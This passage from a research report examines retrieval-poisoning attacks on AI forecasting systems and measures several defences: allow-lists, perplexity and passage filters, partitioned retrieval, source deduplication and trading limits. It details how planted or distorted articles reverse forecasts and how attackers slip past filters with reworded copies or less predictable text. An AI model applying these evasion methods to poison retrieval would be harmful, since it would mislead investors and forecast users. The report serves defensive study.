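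Missing context can mislead a forecast as much as slanted coverage. All three models gave a probability of at least 0.91 that President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before June, because he was due to attend the pope's funeral. The control model, which had access to the outcome, gave 0.33. The three models reasoned correctly about what heads of state usually wear but gave too little weight to his refusal to wear a suit during the war, an error that a search for fabricated articles would not have caught.

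### What live tests add, and why they seldom measure a forecast

To affect a forecast, a false page on the open web has to enter the search index before the forecast is made, rank high enough for the system to read it, and still be online when the system searches. Suppose the chances of these three events are 60%, 50% and 80%. If they are independent, the system reads the page 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of the time. If reading it reverses three quarters of opposed forecasts, the attack reverses about 18% of them, not counting forecasts that change by chance.

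Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for forecasting systems. Germain got a page into AI answers within a day, but Notopoulos failed with another page on the same subject. Zhang and colleagues warn that search engines may later drop a page they once ranked highly, but the study didn't measure how long false posts survive moderation. Survival times probably vary enormously. Moderators can delete a forum post quickly, but one editor's invented articles about Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade.

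The three probabilities may also be linked. A highly ranked page is more likely to reach a forecaster, but more people will see it and may report it. An obscure page could stay up for years because so few people read it.

The main obstacle to better measurements is ethical. Germain could publish a lie about hot dogs without hurting anyone, but a false report about a listed company or an election could mislead investors or voters. Zhang and colleagues refused to post false text for this reason. But harmless lies tend to be about subjects that nobody pays a system to forecast.

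Live tests also lack the comparison that makes archive experiments informative, which is the same system's forecast on the same question and day without the false page. Once the page is online, outsiders can't remove it from a closed product's search results and run the question again. Comparing forecasts from before and after publication doesn't isolate the page's effect, because genuine news arrives in between.

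Counting how often chatbots repeat false claims, as NewsGuard did, doesn't measure how much those claims change forecasts. A chatbot could repeat the story of the Danish instructor while barely changing its forecast of whether Denmark will send more aircraft to Ukraine. Chen and colleagues found that, with the fake authority and its supporting pages, 15% of the answers that didn't endorse the attacker's claim still moved noticeably towards it. A similar shift in a forecast could change a trade even if the system never repeated the false claim.

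## Defences that have been measured

Researchers can also test a defence on a frozen archive by repeating an attack with the defence switched on. Only two studies appear to have done this with forecasts, one by Lu and Zhang and one by Zhang and Stadie. Other researchers have tested similar defences on factual questions, which are easier to protect because genuine documents already contain the answer.

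These tests also need to cover cases without an attack, because nobody attacks most of the questions a forecaster answers. A system that discarded every article would be safe from planted ones, but it could not use the news to forecast.

### Publisher allow-lists

An allow-list accepts articles only from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang approved the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive, out of about 10,600. They then attacked their basic Qwen forecaster with five planted articles per question. Without a defence, this attack reversed 74% of opposed forecasts.

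The list of approved publishers removed planted articles that carried the names of obscure publishers, and only 14% of opposed forecasts reversed, about the rate expected by chance. When the researchers put the names of approved publishers on the same articles, 77% of the forecasts reversed. The list barely changed accuracy on clean questions, where the Brier score went from 0.250 to 0.248 (lower is better).

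How easily a real attacker could do this depends on where the archive gets the publisher's name. If it copies the name from the page, anyone can forge it. If it records the web domain that served the page, the attacker has to get the article onto an approved site. That may only require a fee. Zhang and Stadie point out that an allow-list would admit the paid press-release wires their attacker uses. Official sites can also carry planted information, as when the fake Avon bid appeared on the SEC's own database.

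Choosing publishers by how much they publish is also risky. The Pravda network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, which could get some of its sites onto such a list. An editor could remove them by hand, but a stricter list would also exclude small local outlets, which may be the only ones covering a by-election or a minor company's contract. That loss could easily go unnoticed in an average score over 500 questions.

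### Filters for machine-like text

Language models tend to write predictable prose, and a filter can measure this with perplexity. If a model gives the *n* words of an article the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, each based on the words before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ *n*)

A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words. Lu and Zhang's planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine articles. A filter that removed articles below a perplexity cutoff removed every planted article and 5% of genuine ones. It still removed 92% of planted articles when a different model from the one that wrote them calculated the perplexity.

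The researchers then generated planted articles with less predictable wording, which raised their median perplexity to 5.8. The filter caught only 31% of these, and the rest still reversed 67% of opposed forecasts.

Better writing may be enough to pass such a filter, even if no one is trying to evade it. Zhang and Stadie ran a different detector on their articles but didn't use it to select them. About a third of the stock articles fell outside the normal range for genuine news, but only 4 of the 230 articles written for market questions did. The model that wrote the market articles had first read genuine passages on the subject.

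A style filter also doesn't check whether a story is true. It would have found no machine style in the fake Avon bid, which dates from 2015, before language models could have written it. And it could reject a genuine company report that someone drafted with a language model.

### Passage filtering

Passage filtering uses a model to check whether each retrieved passage is false. Microsoft and NVIDIA already offer tools that screen retrieved text, mainly for hidden instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant material. Zhang and Stadie applied this kind of screening to invented news. The forecasting model received each of the five passages separately, along with the date, and classified it as fabricated or not. The system dropped the flagged passages, and the same model forecast from the rest. In 5% of cases no passages were left, and the model had to forecast from the question alone.

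The filter cut the share of forecasts that reversed from 74% to 23% on 100 stock questions with the planted article forced into the context, and from 67% to 17% on the ForecastBench stock questions. Both lower rates are close to the rate at which forecasts reverse by chance. The filter also removed the damage to accuracy on the ForecastBench questions where the attacker pushed towards the wrong outcome.

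The wording of the filter's task seems to matter. One of the single-search systems had a built-in check that dropped passages it graded as incorrect, but the planted article still reversed 84% of that system's opposed forecasts, about the same share as in the others.

The filter removed 99.7% of planted articles, but it also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers had added as fresh news. Models can't verify events from after their training, so the filter is most likely to wrongly remove the recent reports that a forecaster most needs.

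This made the forecasts less extreme. After filtering, only 37% of the clean forecasts that had been large enough to act on were still large enough and in the same direction. With the filter, 27% of clean decisions (up, down or no call) changed, compared with 18% when the researchers reran the undefended system, so the filter caused about 9 percentage points of the change.

Suppose someone attacks 10 of a fund's 1,000 questions, the system reads every planted article, and half of its forecasts on those questions initially go against the outcome the attacker wants. Without the filter, about 3.7 forecasts reverse (10 × 0.5 × 0.74), and with it about 1.2 do. The filter therefore prevents two or three reversals, but it also changes about 90 decisions on the other 990 questions (990 × 0.09). Many of those changes would be trades the fund no longer makes. The filter is worth using only if following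 an attacker costs the fund far more than missing an ordinary trade.

Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, but this is only weakly reassuring because the forecaster had little accuracy on these stock questions to begin with.

On 46 questions, the filter removed only 35% of distorted articles, and distorted articles reversed 32% of opposed forecasts whether the filter was on or off. The filter still helps because it forces the attacker to use distortion, which is a weaker method than inventing an event.

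### Partitioned retrieval and its origin

A different approach accepts that the system will read some planted articles and limits how much each one can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence for systems that search before they answer. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group on its own, so a false passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. It then combines the answers.

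For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote across the groups. If the leading answer is ahead by more votes than there are corrupted passages, those passages cannot change the result, whatever text they contain and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Xiang and colleagues could therefore calculate that, with one of ten passages corrupted, one model was certain to answer 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 81% without an attack. For short written answers, which are harder to combine, the guaranteed figure was between 26% and 38%.

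In actual attacks, the attacker got the intended answer at most 15% of the time with the defence, compared with up to 100% without it. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defence. Once five of the ten passages were corrupted, the guarantee covered no questions.

This method suits forecasts because they are numbers, so a system can combine them by taking the median. In Zhang and Stadie's version, a fixed rule assigns every passage in the archive to one of eight parts, effectively at random. Each of eight runs searches only its own part and makes a forecast, and the system reports the median.

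### What the median guarantees

If planted articles reach fewer than half the runs, the median forecast stays within the range of the unaffected runs' forecasts.

The median of eight runs is the average of the fourth and fifth forecasts, ordered from lowest to highest. Suppose planted articles have reached three runs, leaving five clean ones. The fifth forecast can't be higher than every clean one, because the top four forecasts would then all have to come from affected runs, and there are only three. For the same reason, the fourth can't be lower than every clean one. Both forecasts are therefore within the clean range, and so is their average.

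As an example, take eight clean forecasts of 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.45. An attacker wants a higher probability, and each planted article makes the run that reads it forecast 0.95. In the worst case, the articles reach the runs with the lowest forecasts first:

| Runs affected | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.504 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.588 |
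| 4 | 0.700 | 0.669 |

The mean forecast rises above 0.5 once two runs are affected. The median stays below 0.45, the highest clean forecast, until four runs are affected, when it rises to 0.70, the average of 0.45 and 0.95.

Keeping the median between the lowest and highest clean forecasts doesn't always prevent a reversal. If the clean forecasts range from 0.42 to 0.58, one affected run can move the median across 0.5. Stock forecasts close to zero have the same problem.

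The guarantee also depends on the number of planted articles, so one person who publishes five is as dangerous as five people who publish one each. If each article stays in one part, three articles can affect at most three of the eight runs. Four articles can affect four runs if they all land in different parts, which happens 41% of the time (7/8 × 6/8 × 5/8).

An operator could split the archive into more parts, but withstanding 16 planted articles would take at least 33. If the archive held 3,000 passages, each part would then have only about 90, compared with 375 when there are eight parts, so each run would forecast from much less news.

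### Partitioning tested on forecasts

Zhang and Stadie found that, with one planted article, partitioning cut the reversal rate from 82% to 14%. This comparison favours the defence, because the article reached all eight undefended runs but only one run under partitioning. When the systems searched for themselves on the ForecastBench stock questions, the article reversed 22% of opposed forecasts with the single hybrid search and 14% with the partitioned system, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Partitioning had less to prevent there, because a single search often misses the article.

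Four articles that reported the same invented event from different angles raised the partitioned system's reversal rate from 15% to 38%. The undefended eight-run system reached 33% on the same questions, so partitioning no longer gave measurable protection. On the ForecastBench questions, even reworded copies raised the rate from 14% to 34%.

Reworded copies barely helped the attacker when the archive was undivided, but partitioning puts them in different parts, so they no longer compete with each other. Each copy also competes with only about an eighth of the genuine news, which makes it easier to find.

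The single article reached 14% of runs, slightly more than the one in eight (12.5%) expected if the whole article were in one part of the archive. The archive splits articles into 220-word passages and assigns each passage separately, so pieces of this article probably ended up in different parts. An operator could avoid this by assigning whole articles.

On days without an attack, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% when the researchers reran the undefended eight-run system. It also weakened the response to a new, genuine article by about a third. A genuine story that only one newspaper has published reaches one run, just as a planted article does, so it has little effect on the median.

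Lu and Zhang tested a version that separates the articles after the search. It makes one forecast from each article, plus one without any, and takes the median. This cut the share of opposed forecasts that reversed from 56% to 18% with one planted article, and from 74% to 52% with five. Each question had only about seven forecasts, so most of them could come from the five planted articles.

Unlike the other defences, this one improved the forecasts when there was no attack, from a Brier score of 0.250 to 0.222. Reading one article at a time reduces these small models' upward bias. Larger models may not have the same bias, so they may improve less.

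### Giving higher-ranked sources more weight

While RobustRAG treats every passage equally, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to pages that a search engine ranks highly, on the assumption that these are harder to fake.

Their system has a language model answer the question from each page separately. Another model compares the answers in pairs and marks which ones contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. In one example with five pages, pages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do pages 1, 2 and 5. These sets are the same size, so the system keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages.

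Checking every possible set takes too long when there are many pages. For 50 results, the system instead draws 20 random pairs of pages, choosing higher-ranked ones more often, and looks for agreement between the answers they produce. Each page has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the top result has about 175 times the weight of the last.

Shen and colleagues prove that the method for smaller sets will very probably exclude every corrupted page if at most a fifth of the pages are corrupted. The proof assumes that there are enough pages and that the model rarely makes mistakes about contradictions. With a model that never makes mistakes, the method works whenever fewer than half the pages are corrupted.

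In a test on news questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, ReliabilityRAG answered 76% correctly without an attack, 70% when the top page contained hidden instructions, and 76% when the tenth page did. RobustRAG answered 71%, 68% and 70% correctly in the same three conditions. When writing biographies without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61.

It also held up fairly well when Shen and colleagues corrupted up to 20 of 50 pages (40%), but these were the lowest-ranked pages. With the paper's standard weights, the bottom 20 pages have less than 4% of the total weight. If an attacker held the top three places, nearly half of the random pairs would include a planted page.

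News forecasting may be closer to that second case. When Lu and Zhang planted five articles, the highest of them ranked between third and fourth on average. ReliabilityRAG's assumption is more reasonable for commercial search engines, which also consider a site's reputation.

Contradictions are also harder to define for forecasts. An invented report that a regulator has fined a company doesn't contradict an article about the company's sales, and forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 can both be reasonable. Someone would have to choose how far apart forecasts must be to count as contradictory, and test whether that rule throws out real news.

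### The two defences together

Distorted articles that pass the filter can still reach only a few of the partitioned runs, and copies that spread across the partitions are usually easy for the filter to catch. Zhang and Stadie therefore combined the two defences: each of the eight runs searches its own part, filters its five passages and makes a forecast, and the system takes the median. The table shows how often opposed forecasts reversed:

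| Articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 1 distorted | 12% | 6% |
| 4 distorted | 17% | 7% |
| 8 distorted | 19% | 14% |
| 16 distorted | 26% | 18% |

Even without an attack, 9% of forecasts reversed when the researchers ran the undefended eight-run system twice. Measured against that floor, the combination stopped both kinds of attack when there were four articles. Invented articles got past the filter in fewer than 1% of runs, however many parts they had reached.

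The protection weakened as the number of distorted articles grew. With 16 distorted articles, at least one got past the filter in 38% of runs. On 38% of questions, this happened in most of the eight runs, which is enough to control the median forecast. If forecasts on those questions reversed at the 32% rate measured for a distorted article, and the rest at the 9% floor, the overall rate would be 0.38 × 0.32 + 0.62 × 0.09 = 18%, which matches the measured rate.

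Zhang and Stadie say that 16 distorted articles beat the combination of defences. Their preset criterion was a statistically clear rise of at least 10 percentage points over the result for four articles, and the rise was 11 points (95% range 2 to 20). The difference from the floor is less certain, at 9 points (range −3 to 20) on only 42 questions. Overall, the attack changed 17% of decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run, a statistically significant difference. The protection probably does weaken, but it is very uncertain by how much.

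Even without an attack, the combination changed the forecasts a lot:

| | Undefended eight-run system | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean decisions changed | 9% (plain re-run) | 29% |
| Forecasts too small to act on | 62% | 76% |
| Genuine passages discarded | none | 39% |
| Model calls per forecast | 8 | 48 |

Of the 48 calls, 40 check passages (five for each of the eight runs) and eight make forecasts. Their cost is a minor problem. A single-search forecast cost about $0.003 in these experiments, so if checking a passage costs no more than making a forecast, the 48 calls cost at most about 14 cents, compared with 26 cents per question for the rebuilt AIA Forecaster without any defence.

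The lost decisions matter more. With this defence, a user can act on 24% of forecasts instead of 38%, a drop of more than a third. That would help an attacker who wants a rival's system to return more no calls.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences on factual questions. Combined methods also did best there, but they gave only partial protection. Methods that tried to detect and remove poisoned texts made almost no difference to most of the attacks. Zhang and Stadie's filter caught far more, possibly because it used newer models and discarded so much genuine text.

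### Systems that search the open web

An operator can partition an archive only if they control its index, the catalogue that the search tool looks through. A system that uses a commercial search engine gets results from across the web. It can't limit each agent's search to a different part of the web, so one planted page can appear in the results of all ten agents.

The operator can still separate pages after the search, as Xiang and colleagues did with Google results. But the guarantee then holds only if planted pages are a minority of the useful results, and Lu and Zhang's five planted articles usually weren't. The method also suits a single search better than agents that choose their next search based on what they have just read. To stop a planted page from influencing later searches, the system would have to keep the agents' research separate throughout, including any final search by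 a supervisor.

The filter works on any retrieved text, so these systems can use it, but Zhang and Stadie tested it only with simpler ones. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents read about 22 passages each, so the filter would need up to 220 extra calls per question and would still let most distorted articles through.

Genuine coverage gives some protection without any change to the system. In the 2025 benchmark, adding more texts that contained the correct answer cut the success rate of one version of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 11% on one set of questions and from 81% to 20% on another. No genuine article can contain the answer to a question about the future, but plenty of news on the same subject can keep a planted article out of the search results, as it did for the questions about price levels. An open-web forecaster has neither this protection nor a partition on a question that almost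 nobody has written about.

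## What robustness would require

A forecasting system is robust to poisoning if no single independent source can move its forecast, or the decision based on it, by more than a set limit, and the system still responds to true new reports. The second condition is needed because a system that ignored the news would stay within any limit but could forecast badly, as the AIA Forecaster's poor score without search shows.

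The two aims conflict when a true report from a single source looks the same as an invented one, because a system that reacts to one will also react to the other. Wang and Saxena make this argument about any filter that judges a single item from its text alone. A true report of a chief executive's arrest and an invented one can have the same structure, tone and kind of detail, and differ only in whether the arrest happened. If such a filter blocks more of the invented reports, it will also block more of the true ones.

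Models can still detect some differences between planted and genuine reports, but better writing can remove them. A lasting defence therefore needs information from outside the text, such as who published the report, who else has confirmed the event and who would gain from a lie.

### How much to believe one report

Suppose there is a 2% chance that regulators will withdraw Starship's launch licence this week. If they do, a given news outlet reports it 90% of the time. If they don't, an invented report of it appears with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the system's belief after one report should be:

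belief = (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × *f*)

Suppose also that the chance of a launch is 70% with the licence and 5% without it. The table shows the probabilities the system should assign to the licence and to the launch.

| Evidence | Belief that the licence is gone | Launch forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 2% | 69% |
| One report, *f* = 0.1% | 95% | 8% |
| One report, *f* = 5% | 27% | 53% |
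| Two independent reports, *f* = 5% | 87% | 14% |
| Two reports from one attacker, *f* = 5% | 27% | 53% |

The same article should produce a forecast of 8% or 53%, depending on how often people invent such reports. Two independent reports are much stronger evidence than one, because two unconnected people would rarely invent the same event (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%). But an attacker who has written one false report can easily publish another, so the second adds no evidence. A system that mistakes the pair for independent reports will make its forecast too high.

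Each independent report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 0.9 ÷ *f*, which is 900 when *f* is 0.1% and 18 when it is 5%. This factor is a natural choice for the limit in the definition. If *f* is 5%, no source should multiply the odds by more than 18, however detailed or dramatic its report.

Nobody has measured *f* for forecasting questions. It should rise with the stakes, because more people will find an attack profitable. One fixed discount for all news would therefore be too large for low-stakes questions and too small for high-stakes ones. An operator could instead use a higher *f* when a market is large, when the forecast is close to a trading threshold, or when someone has just bought heavily on the side a report supports. A fund that trades large sums on its forecasts also raises its own *f*, because it gives attackers a reason to target it. These estimates would be rough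 but could still change a decision, because in this example belief falls below 50% once *f* passes about 1.8%.

### Proving where a report came from

A publisher can attach a digital signature to an article, which lets a reader check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains an open standard for signed records of a file's origin and edits. The standard's designers concentrated on images, video and audio, but the principle also applies to text.

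Signatures would be most useful against distorted articles, which passage filters often miss. Changing "days" to "weeks" in a signed report would invalidate the signature. But an attacker could remove the signature, so the system would also need to know which publishers normally sign their work and distrust unsigned copies.

Signatures are less effective against an invented article, because its author can sign it too. Wang and Saxena note that a signature "binds origin, not truth". They suggest that trading agents act only on claims signed by the company concerned, and give an EDGAR filing number as an example of proof. The fake Avon bid was also filed on EDGAR, so a system would still have to check the bidder's identity.

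Requiring signatures would also exclude many true stories, since leaks and early rumours rarely carry them. Wang and Saxena say the infrastructure for their proposal doesn't exist yet. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, they found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets.

An easier option is to give less weight to pages from unknown or very new websites. Zhang and Stadie suggest weighting passages by their source or by how long they have been in the search index, but nobody has tested this on a forecaster. Giving less weight to new pages would also penalise breaking news.

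### Counting sources instead of articles

News outlets often copy each other. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies in other outlets and found one for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so it missed many copies. Most of the copies they examined were news agency stories or stories shared between newspapers through common ownership or syndication deals.

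They also tested whether models mistake copies for confirmation. They gave models claims about invented people, so the models couldn't check them against anything they had learned, and asked whether each claim was true. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2, an even smaller model, went from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could raise its rate only slightly.

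Telling a model about the copying isn't a reliable remedy. When a note said that the three reports were reprints of one wire story, phi4 and Llama 3.2 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims after reading one report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false, rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one.

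Removing the copies before the model reads them worked better. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each lie had one original report and ten copies, and compared several rules for accepting claims:

| Rule | True claims accepted | Copied lies accepted | Reworded lies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Accept after two apparently independent reports | 50% | 57% | 100% |
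| phi4 decides after reading all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% |
| phi4 decides after reading one report from each group of copies | 50% | 33% | 67% |

Counting reports was the worst rule, because lies had more copies than most true stories. Counting apparently independent reports failed whenever the copy detector made a mistake. The detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>, or 57%. In this simulation, sending more copies therefore helped an attacker, even though the system discarded the copies it detected.

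The detector compared wording, so it missed every article that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues then tried comparing the names, figures and quotations in two articles. They defined the later article's novelty as the share of these details that the earlier one lacks. If the later article has 20 details and 4 are new, its novelty is 0.2. They treated anything below 0.4 as a copy. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

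But it caught only 17% of real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists who rewrite a press release usually add their own details. In such cases, the system has to trace where each claim came from.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a model instructions for finding each source's "evidence root", the place where its support for a claim ultimately comes from. Two reporters who each interview witnesses count as independent, but two who cite the same company statement count as one source. A model that followed these instructions correctly would count the fake Los Angeles poll and the campaign and newspaper that repeated it as one source. But an attacker can hide the connection by inventing separate witnesses for each article, and Metales and colleagues found no solution to sources that coordinate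 without copying each other.

Zhang and Stadie propose the same kind of grouping for forecasters and point out that nobody knows how much genuine news forecasters would lose. The simulation gives a first indication. Reading one report per group of copies reduced accepted lies by 10 to 24 percentage points across four models and accepted truths by at most 4.2 points. But these models were deciding which claims to learn, and a forecaster that must estimate an event's consequences might lose more.

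### Combining sources when some are hostile

A system that has separated its sources still has to combine them. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, look for the best way to do this when up to *k* of *n* experts may lie. The liars know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can work together. Each expert reports either a high or a low chance of the event, and the person combining the reports doesn't know how the honest experts' information overlaps.

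Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret, which is how much worse it does than an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest experts' reports and knows how their information is related. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best rule is a truncated mean, which drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest. If 2 of 8 honest experts say "high" and two liars also say "high", the average rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The truncated mean drops two reports from each end, which leaves 2 "high" reports out of 6, or 0.33. If the penalty is the squared error, as in the Brier score, the best rule has a slightly different formula.

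These results hold only when liars are a small enough share of the experts. The bound on the extra regret grows with γ ÷ (1 − 2γ), where γ is the liars' share. That ratio is 0.125 when 10% of the experts are liars and 0.75 when 30% are. The total number of experts doesn't matter, so running 100 agents instead of 10 gives no extra protection if the planted article reaches the same share of them.

Guo and Kong also assume that the honest experts are equally accurate. News sources differ in accuracy, and the reporter who breaks a true story may be the only one who knows it. A truncated mean would drop that report along with the lies. Guo and Kong show that a small group of liars can do serious damage in a more general model without this symmetry.

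Overlap between sources is a problem even when everyone is honest. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work by Levy and Razin on someone who understands each source separately but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. A forecaster that finds ten articles about the same event has much the same problem. Better formulas for combining them can limit the resulting errors, but tracing the articles to their original sources would show how they are related.

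### Rules for acting on a single source

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor detected weak sourcing in many attacked runs, but the system had no rule for handling it. Zhang and Stadie suggest discounting events supported by only one source, which would need no additional model calls. The program that combines the forecasts should probably apply this discount, because Lu and Zhang's cautious forecaster was easily misled despite instructions to distrust single-source reports.

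Rejecting every claim that has only one source would mean rejecting many true ones. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that required two apparently independent reports accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had only one source, but 22% when four fifths did. The rule still accepted more than 40% of the copied lies.

A better option is to give the report partial weight and limit the system's response. Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, so that no single unverified item can change a portfolio by more than a fixed fraction. With a limit of 10% of buying power, their agent would have committed $2,000 after a false report instead of about $16,000. This would cut an attacker's gain from the trade by seven eighths and might make the attack unprofitable.

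The fund would lose the same share of its profit on true reports. The limit would also have to cover all unverified reports about a company together, or an attacker could invent several events and get a trade from each. Wang and Saxena expect operators to adopt such limits early because they are easy to add, but haven't measured how well the limits work.

Waiting can also help, because it shows whether anyone confirms the story. In the Starship example with *f* at 5%, suppose a second independent outlet would report a real withdrawal within a day 90% of the time. If it does, belief rises from 27% to 87%. If it reports nothing in that time, the odds are multiplied by 0.1 ÷ 0.95 and belief falls to about 4%. Only five minutes after the original report, the second outlet's silence would barely lower belief.

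Waiting a day may wipe out a short-term trader's profit but does very little harm to a government planning for next winter. Large decisions could also require a person to contact the company or regulator, as the people running the poll databases contacted Median. For smaller decisions, the system could search for confirmation itself, but it would have to exclude the original article and any copies or rewrites of it.

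### Showing uncertainty and finding its cause

When sources conflict, a single probability can hide the disagreement. Suppose five runs forecast 0.30 and three forecast 0.95. The median is 0.30, so a user who sees only that number won't know that three runs found something that led them to a much higher forecast. Lu and Zhang recommend combining forecasts so that the uncertainty widens when the forecasts disagree.

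For a disputed event, the system could give its forecast under each possibility and the probability that the report is true: a 5% chance of launch if regulators have withdrawn the licence, a 70% chance if they haven't, and a 27% chance that the report of the withdrawal is true. The user could see that checking one fact would settle most of the uncertainty. The model would have to estimate three numbers separately, which is harder than estimating one. If a fund stops trading whenever its sources conflict, a rival could easily halt it by planting a false report, though missing a trade usually costs the fund less than making the trade the attacker wants.

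An operator can look for a decisive source by removing each source in turn and forecasting again. If the forecast is 0.14 with all sources and 0.69 without one of them, that source lowered the forecast by 0.55. The definition of robustness limits the size of this change, which the operator can measure before the outcome is known.

If two articles carry the same invented story, removing only one to test its influence may not change the forecast, because the other still supports it. The operator has to remove everything that traces back to the same source in a single test. Each comparison also needs repeated runs, since forecasts vary by chance.

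Measuring how much each article influences a forecast might take a few dozen inexpensive model calls for a system that reads five passages. It would be far more expensive for ten agents that choose each search after reading earlier results, because removing one article could change all their later searches. A large influence is a reason to investigate an article but doesn't show that it was planted, because a true scoop would also have a large influence.

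### What an adequate test would include

Existing tests measure the response to lies more carefully than the response to true news, because researchers didn't choose control articles as dramatic as the planted ones. To fix this, they could collect real scoops that one outlet published hours before the others, and freeze the searchable archive just after the first report appeared. A robust system should change its forecasts more after these scoops than after invented reports of similar events. If a defence reduces both reactions by the same proportion, it has only made the system less responsive to news.

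A robustness test also needs to try each question with articles arguing for yes and with articles arguing for no, and report the two sets of results separately. If Lu and Zhang had tested only the articles arguing for no, the attack would have looked helpful.

The attackers in the test should know which defence they face and be allowed to adapt to it, using up to a fixed number of articles. When Metales and colleagues had a model add a few invented details to its rewrites, their method caught 74% of them, down from 91%. Zhang and Stadie didn't optimise their articles against the passage filter, so an attacker who did might beat it more often than their results suggest.

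Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same false-positive rate, which is the share of decisions on days without an attack that a defence wrongly blocks or changes. Otherwise, a filter can look better just because it rejects more news. They also recommend reporting results at a range of thresholds, since a fund and a government agency may tolerate different false-positive rates. The comparison should include a plain re-run of the undefended system, as Zhang and Stadie's does, to show how many decisions change by chance.

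Samples need to be larger too. A test needs about 220 independent opposed forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reversal rate of 18% from a floor of 9% at the usual 5% significance level. Zhang and Stadie's test with 16 distorted articles had only 42 questions, although a paired comparison needs fewer forecasts.

Live search is the hardest part to test safely. Researchers could publish harmless, truthful pages and record how soon search engines find them and how high they rank. They could then insert a false article at those positions in a test system's search results, without putting it online. This would give more realistic estimates of exposure, though a harmless page might attract less attention and fewer links than a sensational lie.

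### Making attacks more expensive

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The Commodity Exchange Act and Rule 180.1 set similar limits for markets that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees, including prediction markets such as Kalshi.

On 31 July 2026, the CFTC settled its first manipulation case involving a prediction market, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union*. The agency found that Santos, a former congressman, had traded contracts on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plans. He bought "yes" contracts, asked his followers on X what kind of suit he should wear, and sold after the price rose. He later insisted in a video that he would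 attend, and began buying "no" contracts about 40 minutes afterwards. He sold those at a profit after posting that he was watching from an airport.

The case shows that the CFTC will treat misleading public posts as manipulation when the person who wrote them profits from the price change. Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profit, pay an equal penalty and stop trading on CFTC-registered markets for three years. Someone who expected only those payments and didn't care about the ban would still profit on average if regulators caught fewer than half of such schemes. The penalties in the Avon case were far larger relative to the profits.

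Kalshi also bans people from trading on events they can influence, however slightly, and has fined and suspended two political candidates for betting on their own races. The ban wouldn't cover most people who plant false reports. Someone who invents a story about Starship's licence can influence the forecast and the price but not the launch, so Kalshi would have to rely on other rules against manipulation.

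The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits anyone, whether or not they trade, from spreading false or misleading signals about a financial instrument through the media or the internet if they knew, or should have known, that the information was false. This would cover a planted article about a listed company. Whether it covers prediction markets is less clear, because it applies to financial instruments and some national regulators, including France's, have treated Polymarket as gambling.

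American rules for prediction markets were still changing in late 2026. In September the CFTC told platforms to address the higher risk of manipulation before listing bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event (Keely, 2026, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). On 23 November it finalised permanent reporting rules for certain event contracts whose traders put up the full stake in advance, replacing temporary arrangements from 2017 (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*).

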